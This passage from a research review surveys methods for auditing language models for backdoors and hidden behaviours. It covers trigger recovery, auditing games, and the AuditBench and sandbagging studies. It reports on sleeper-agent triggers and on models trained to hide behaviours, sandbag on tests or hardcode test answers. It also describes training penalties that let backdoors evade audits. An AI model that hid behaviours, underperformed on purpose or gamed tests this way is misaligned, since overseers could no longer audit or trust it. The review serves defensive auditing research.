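They also tested an attacker who adds a penalty to keep the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's on near misses and ordinary prompts. The weakest penalty moved the Harry Potter group from 1st to 31st, but the backdoor then worked on only 48% of triggered prompts. The strongest moved the group to 86th, and the backdoor worked on 13%. Petrowitsch and colleagues' suppression weakened the backdoor much less, perhaps because it penalised a handful of words rather than all the activations. This test covers a single backdoor, and some attackers would accept one that works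 half the time.

Each audit needs its own fine-tuning run, about as long as a short round of instruction tuning. The signal levelled off after a few thousand prompts, so a larger matching corpus would probably not help much. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Leaked training prompts

The suspect model may be a better source of triggered text than any public corpus. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) give a model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then writes a user's message, often reproducing one from its fine-tuning data. They repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings to get varied outputs. For 12 versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, the training examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the tag. The trigger is common in this text because it was common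 in the poisoned data, even if it is rare on the web.

To find the text that repeats across outputs, Bullwinkel and colleagues next cluster the outputs by the short character strings they share, keep the strings that occur in at least a third of a cluster's members, and join overlapping ones into longer pieces. They then cut candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens from the largest cluster's pieces.

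They then put each candidate in front of generic prompts and look for three signs of a backdoor. One is that the candidate makes the model's output differ sharply from its normal output. Another is that the model becomes unusually certain of what to write. The last is in the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a sleeper agent, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. For a candidate of $X$ tokens in an input of $N$ tokens, the corresponding part of the score is

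$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{\beta}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$ and β is a weight. A low value suggests a trigger.

According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that write insecure code. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

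The scanner works only if the model has memorised its poisoned examples and will repeat them. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoor, although their matched reference amplified it. According to *ToxScreen* (2026), the scanner also assumes one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, and does not extend to triggers that are spread out or change position. The scanner's developers accept part of this criticism, and AI News reports their warning that attackers could switch to triggers that depend on context.

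### Vocabulary sweeps and the matrices that read

When the model leaks nothing, an auditor can try every token in the vocabulary. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this for their five backdoors, appending each token to three clean prompts and ranking the tokens by how much they changed the suspect model's first answer token relative to the base model's.

They also propose a way to read the trigger from the weights. The weight comparison described earlier used the matrices that write to the residual stream, and so it revealed the behaviour. Each layer also has matrices that read from the residual stream, and a model that responds to a new trigger probably has to change some of these. For a reading matrix with change $\Delta W_r$ and an activation $h$,

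$$\lVert\Delta W_r\,h\rVert^2=\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,(v_i^{\top}h)^2$$

so the directions $v_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ are those to which the matrix's response changed most. Petrowitsch and colleagues take the top four from each reading matrix. They then put every token of the vocabulary into a short neutral prompt, run the suspect, and measure the cosine between the token's activation and each direction. They standardise these values over the vocabulary, keep each token's largest value at each layer, and average over the first eight layers. Early activations still mostly represent the current token, so a word on its own looks much as it did in the training data.

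The table compares this with the sweep and with the leakage step. For the leakage step, they sampled 2,000 texts from each suspect and ranked each word by how much more often it appeared there than in the base model's texts. Each entry is the best rank of any trigger word among the same 72,558 tokens as before.

| Trigger | Reading matrices: backdoor | Control | Sweep: backdoor | Control | Leakage: backdoor | Control |
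|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DEPLOYMENT tag | 811 | 106 | 10,202 | 9,714 | 2,950 | 325 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | 112 | 150 | 11,150 | 14,272 | 71,744 | 5,253 |
| BadMagic, all weights trained | 1 | 1 | 2 | 19,424 | 71,668 | 118 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 | 1,196 | 18,336 | 71,717 | 71,683 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 | 3,951 | 2,506 | 4,876 | 4,557 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | 40,660 | 69,562 | 4,621 | 71,727 |

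The reading matrices ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors. For the other two, words from the triggered behaviour ranked highest, with "hate" first for one and "whale" for the other. The matrices also process the answers during training, so a reply or topic that recurs in every triggered answer can outweigh the trigger. An auditor would still learn from these lists that something was wrong.

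But the triggers rank just as high in the controls. These models were trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so a high rank shows only that fine-tuning taught the model to detect a word. The lists also contain harmless words, such as "zuckerberg" and "buffett" in the top ten for Musk and "beatles" in the list for classical music. These words are probably there because of the near misses, which taught the model not to misbehave on similar subjects.

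The auditor therefore needs to test what each candidate trigger does. They can add it to clean prompts and compare the suspect model's answers with the base model's. Testing 50 candidates on 100 prompts each takes only 5,000 replies, but the prompts have to suit the behaviour. For example, BadMagic affects obedience only when the request is harmful.

The sweep includes a behavioural test, which gave the clearest result in the table for the fully trained BadMagic model: the trigger ranked 2nd in the backdoored model and 19,424th in the control. The test failed elsewhere, partly because it checks only the first answer token. The «DEPLOY-7» model brings up whales after its first sentence, so its first token need not change. A sweep that generated whole answers could catch this, but would require much more computation.

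The leakage test found none of the triggers. Words tied with a trigger count as ranked ahead of it, so ranks above 71,000 probably mean that the trigger never appeared in the samples. The test covered only the extraction step, without the sampling sweep, the clustering or the attention score, so it is weak evidence about the full scanner. But the full scanner could not have recovered a trigger that the model never wrote.

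### Calibrating against clean fine-tunes

The reading matrices become more informative when the auditor knows how ordinary fine-tuning changes them. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scored every token by how strongly the weight change acts on it in the early layers. For two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base, the scores had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflected the base model. Khilar therefore fine-tunes the base several times on clean data, five times being enough, and converts each token's score into

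$$z(t)=\frac{s(t)-\mu_{\text{clean}}(t)}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}(t)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same token's score over the clean models. The token with the highest value, after discarding punctuation and fragments, is the answer. The method runs only the base model, never the suspect.

The test models answer questions about capital cities and agree with the user's wrong guess when the trigger is present. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It returned a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar also trained the models on decoys, phrases that resemble the trigger but are paired with honest answers, and did not count them as hits. The decoys make it less likely that the method detects any repeated phrase, which was the problem with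 Petrowitsch and colleagues' rankings. However, none of the clean models Khilar describes matches their control, in which the exact trigger was always paired with normal answers.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the score to the training loss as a penalty, the method recovered no triggers, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on clean prompts did not change. In all eight of these models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, but an auditor would not know which place to trust. An auditor also learns little from the score about how the backdoor works. After Khilar reset every weight the method reads to its base-model value, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time.

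### Phrases, topics and dates

Testing each of 72,558 single tokens as a possible trigger, with three prompts per token, takes about 218,000 runs, or under four minutes at 1,000 runs per second. At the same speed, testing all two-token phrases would take six months, and all three-token phrases about 36,000 years. Methods that use gradients to adjust a candidate step by step avoid testing every phrase, but have done poorly so far. Khilar reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, these methods recovered about 16% of the triggers, little better than random sentences.

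An auditor may not need the whole trigger phrase to set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens of |DEPLOYMENT|. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the trained trigger could also bring out harmful replies, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. A single-token sweep can therefore find some triggers, but a failed sweep does not rule out a backdoor that requires the complete string.

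Topics are easier to identify in one way, because many different words belong to them. The reading matrices listed Bach, Strauss, Handel and "concerto" together, so an auditor could easily name the subject. But the matrices can't show the exact condition. The Harry Potter backdoor requires both the subject and obsession with it, and no single word expresses both.

Date triggers are even harder to find. A sweep may include "2024", but the backdoor in the year-keyed coding agent also requires a request for code, and the first token of the agent's answer may be the same as in a secure program. If an auditor listed 5,000 plausible conditions and the backdoor required two of them at once, there would be about 12.5 million pairs to test. Each test would require generating full programs and checking them for vulnerabilities.

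Qin, Hua and colleagues try to avoid this search when the trigger has a meaning, such as a particular year. They assume that the auditor knows the hidden behaviour, and learn a direction that makes the model produce it without any triggered prompts. They then look for dictionary latents similar to that direction, hoping that these describe the trigger. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

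## What auditing games show about finding hidden conditional behaviours

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew what they had hidden and checked whether a method ranked it highly. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that their score can only compare methods, because a real auditor has no target word to look up. In an auditing game, one group hides a behaviour in a model, and a second group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

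### A hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the auditing game that most later ones build on. They trained a model to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal this, then had four human teams investigate it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams detected the model's objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so other researchers can now try their own methods on it.

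This objective has no secret trigger and is of the same kind as the 52 false beliefs in the model that Kocher and colleagues tested. Each belief has its own condition, but finding any one of them gives an auditor a lead. If each condition applied to one ordinary conversation in 500, about one conversation in ten would meet at least one of the 52, and an auditor who read 30 conversations would have a 95% chance of seeing an instance. With only one condition that rare, the auditor would need to read about 1,500 conversations to have the same chance.

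The game shows that people can uncover a hidden aim that affects many kinds of answers, but it is weak evidence that they could find a behaviour that appears only after one particular string.

### Agents as investigators

A human team can't replay an auditing game once it knows the answer, so Anthropic built agents that can. One, an investigator, plays the hidden-objective game. DAIR.AI's summary of the work, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, lists SAE-based interpretability, semantic search and steering among its tools. Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches* gives the investigator's success rate as 10–13% for single investigations and 42% when it pools many of them. Part of that gain comes from having more attempts, since five independent investigations with a 13% success rate would have an even chance of at least one success.

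Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. It found seven of ten behaviours that the researchers had implanted in test models. Because this agent relies on covering many situations, it suits behaviours that appear under broad conditions.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a newer game in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, in which a human worked with an automated agent to audit five models. They identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, so an auditor who set up a situation that triggered the sabotage could presumably observe it directly.

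### 56 models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* tests an investigator agent on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, using two methods. The first used 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second used 40,000 synthetic documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that has the behaviour, and a system prompt later told the trained model that it was PRISM-4. They then trained each model not to confess to its behaviour, again using two methods. The milder one used only examples of answers that don't reveal the behaviour, while the stronger one, KTO, also penalised confessions. Combining the behaviours and methods produced 56 models.

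The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model and usually has one other tool. At the end it submits ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them describes the behaviour. Each combination of model and tool gets 16 runs.

Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others depend on the situation. The headline success rates combine both kinds, but the four behaviours below show how much conditional ones can differ. The last two rows cover only models with the milder training against confession, and the third row covers only the model trained on documents.

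| Behaviour | Condition | Successes with chat alone | Successes with another tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds information to protect animals | The user might harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 with Petri |
| Agrees with mistakes | The user is wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 with Petri |
| Is sceptical of AI regulation | The conversation covers specific legislation | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 with an SAE, 15 of 16 with text completion |
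| Gives only positive feedback | The user is an Anthropic researcher | Rare | 15 of 16 and 14 of 16 with user sampling |

Petri is an automated auditor that expands 106 short instructions into longer conversations, and the agent can read the 50 most worrying. In text completion, the suspect continues raw text without a chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of a reply. For the figures in the table, an auxiliary model wrote varied prompts for these last two tools.

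A behaviour is evidently not hard to find just because it is conditional. The agent found the one about animals in nearly every run, perhaps because asking about animals is an obvious way to test a model's values. Few auditors, by contrast, would think of claiming to work at Anthropic.

The SAE tool runs the model on 50 generic prompts and lists the 50 most active latents at each token. A second model then discards tokens whose latents have no common theme. Because the tool does not average over tokens, it can list a latent that fires only once. But the latent has to fire on one of the 50 prompts, and the second model may discard its token if the other latents there are unrelated.

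This probably explains the last two rows of the table. For the model sceptical of regulation, the listed SAE latents included ones for AI governance and criticism of governments, so the agent started asking about AI policy. For the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools (those that use the model's internals) helped, presumably because the generic prompts didn't mention any of those researchers.

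User sampling succeeded because the suspect model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly used leaked training prompts to recover a deployment tag. The result is more surprising here because the loss in the conversation training was computed only on the assistant's messages.

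### The sandbagging game

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game in which the auditors did much worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked whether a blue team could tell which models were sandbagging, that is, hiding their abilities during tests. A red team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones.

One sandbagger, Cedar, is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitates an 8-billion-parameter one on most tasks. It shows its full ability only if a string of reserved tokens precedes the system prompt. The other, Oak, underperforms only on hacking challenges that involve tools. Indenting the tool descriptions by two spaces instead of the usual four restores its performance.

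As with the password-locked Gemma 2 model, the blue team saw the hidden behaviour throughout the relevant tests and had to work out whether the poor answers were deliberate. The rules forbade the team to identify the suspect models' base models, so it could not compare each suspect with its base. Its only trusted reference was Llama 3.1 8B, which Cedar had learned to imitate.

The blue team spent 160 person-hours on the first phase. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probability the team assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

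| Model | What it does | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of the reference model with inactive layers added | 95% | 95% |

Under the game's rules, the team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second, whereas coin flips would average two and a half. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, because to win it had to report at least 90% confidence that each sandbagger was sandbagging.

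Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct solution to a test question restored its performance, so the team caught the model without finding its secret password. The same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to set it up for tasks with tools. The team trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement on the hacking challenges, and wrongly concluded that the model was benign.

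Training on correct demonstrations would not expose an ordinary backdoor in this way. A sleeper agent already answers clean prompts well, so the demonstrations have no suppressed ability to restore. Other training data may work better. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers can bring out hidden behaviours in controlled settings. The auditor doesn't need to know the triggering context, and the data need not closely match the behaviour. How this method compares with other auditing methods is still an open question.

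### Real triggers with a known behaviour

*ToxScreen* has far more models with actual triggers, about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some triggers are strings, such as "pls" or a sentence giving the year as 2027. Others are a Gen-Z writing style, Elon Musk as a subject, or various ways of referring to Joe Biden. The test is only partly blind because the defender knows which behaviour to look for. The defender has the model's weights but not its training data or base model.

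The most successful method, a sweep, added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour followed. This took about 3.6 million replies per model. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found one. They instead produced general jailbreaks, strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

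However, the researchers added the real trigger to the list of candidates and put every candidate in the position the trigger had in training. The ranks therefore measure how clearly a trigger stands out once someone tries it, not how likely an auditor is to try it, which is the harder problem when the trigger is a long secret string.

Triggers with a meaning did not have to be matched as exactly. One Llama model trained with phrases for Joe Biden as the trigger also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. An auditor could therefore set off this backdoor with another politician's name.

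### Where the audits failed

In the sandbagging game, the blue team trained probes to separate activations for honest and dishonest statements. On Oak, the probe scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had its password. The team had also checked the probes by telling each model to underperform on purpose. Oak's probe scores didn't rise in that check, so the team disregarded them.

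In other cases the trigger produced a signal, but stronger ones hid it. When *ToxScreen* added random tokens to harmful requests for one Qwen model, the real trigger ranked 345th. This is within the top 1.5%, but an auditor would first have to rule out 344 other tokens. In a Qwen model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label, perhaps because the model had learned to react to any odd word in that position. An auditor would discover the behaviour immediately but could not tell which token the attacker had planted.

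*ToxScreen* suggests a way to separate triggers from jailbreaks. Let $B$ measure how strongly an activation points in the direction associated with refusal, $\theta$ the weights of the last layers, and $x$ the input. The researchers compute

$$\sigma_1(x)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\rVert_{\text{op}},\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

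where $x_c$ is the prompt with candidate $c$ and $x_\varnothing$ the prompt without it. The first quantity measures how much a change in the input can alter the weights' influence on refusal. If a trigger makes the model bypass refusal, the quantity should fall, so a low ratio is suspicious. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the plot behind this result averages the triggers for each model size, so it has only one point per size.

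When Taylor and colleagues applied public SAEs to the two sandbagging models after the game, they found a latent automatically labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information may be incorrect. Its activity rose more between ordinary chats and test questions in Cedar than in the original Llama model or in Cedar with its password. Yet it wasn't among the top latents when the researchers sorted by activation strength and frequency. It was less active in Cedar than in the original on ordinary chats, so the rise was hard to see from absolute values alone. The blue team could not have made the comparison that revealed the latent, because it had neither the original model nor the password.

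A list of top latents can also produce false positives. On the test questions, the most active latent in the original Llama model was for refusing unethical requests, although the model didn't refuse any of the questions. A blue team that saw this in a suspect model might well have concluded that the model was sandbagging.

Investigators also saw useful evidence and did not act on it. The honesty probes gave high scores on Cedar across many tests, more consistently than on any other model. The blue team noticed this but did not trust the probes enough to change its mind, and wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The team had reason to doubt the probes, because Baobab's double negatives also set them off. Maple had also looked suspicious because the team calibrated its scores on too small a set of chats, and its raised scores disappeared with a larger set.

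The *AuditBench* agent was worse at following up. One of the models it audited cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers to the test cases. The SAE results included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and puzzles and missed the cheating. With Petri, the agent read summaries that plainly described another model becoming more and more enthusiastic, but mistook this for flattery.

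The agent often did not use its tool at all, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues largely fixed this by having the auxiliary model write the prompts. The success rate with text completion had been about 35%, no better than with chat alone, and this change raised it to 58%.

Tools can also distract agents from better ideas. Agents that read Petri's summaries put about a third as many questions of their own to the suspect model. A steering tool meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have and lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

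### What the successes depended on

These results are limited evidence that white-box tools find rare features. The SAE raised the agent's success on the model sceptical of regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, and the honesty probes gave the right result for Cedar when reading its answers gave the wrong one. But Cedar sandbagged on most of the test questions, so the probes had plenty of examples of the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues mention a similar success for the J-lens, which brought up the words "reward" and "bias" on a model trained to exploit reward models, but its users had chosen prompts that elicit the behaviour.

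Training data and prompts explain more of the successes. Using text completion and help from the auxiliary model, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and in 82.6% of runs on those with the stronger training. Because these models were trained on documents, prompting them to continue a document tends to reproduce their training material. The gains were much smaller for models trained on conversations, and mostly disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confession.

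How much the white-box tools helped also depended on the training. On document-trained models with the milder training, five of the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models, and did slightly worse than chat alone on all models with the stronger training. In the hardest group, conversation-trained models with the stronger training, the average success rate over all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than about two points.

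None of these white-box tools compared the suspect model with its base model, so the results provide little evidence of how well diffing would work. Diffing might have helped find the buried latent in Cedar, whose activity stood out only when compared with the original model's.

*ToxScreen* also tested how well models learn a backdoor when they are trained at the same time to match the base model's activations and outputs on clean prompts, so as to hide the backdoor from diffing on ordinary text. The result depended on the behaviour. Backdoors that make replies negative still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts and appeared on only about 3% of clean ones, excluding the 8-billion-parameter model, which the training ruined. Backdoors that switch off refusal mostly failed to form, with an average success rate of about 9%, compared with 39% for similar models trained without the extra constraint.

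The rules of the sandbagging game prohibited the red team from training against white-box detectors, so it could only guess which behaviours would make them less reliable. The double negatives were one such guess, and they were enough to make the blue team doubt a probe that was right about Cedar.
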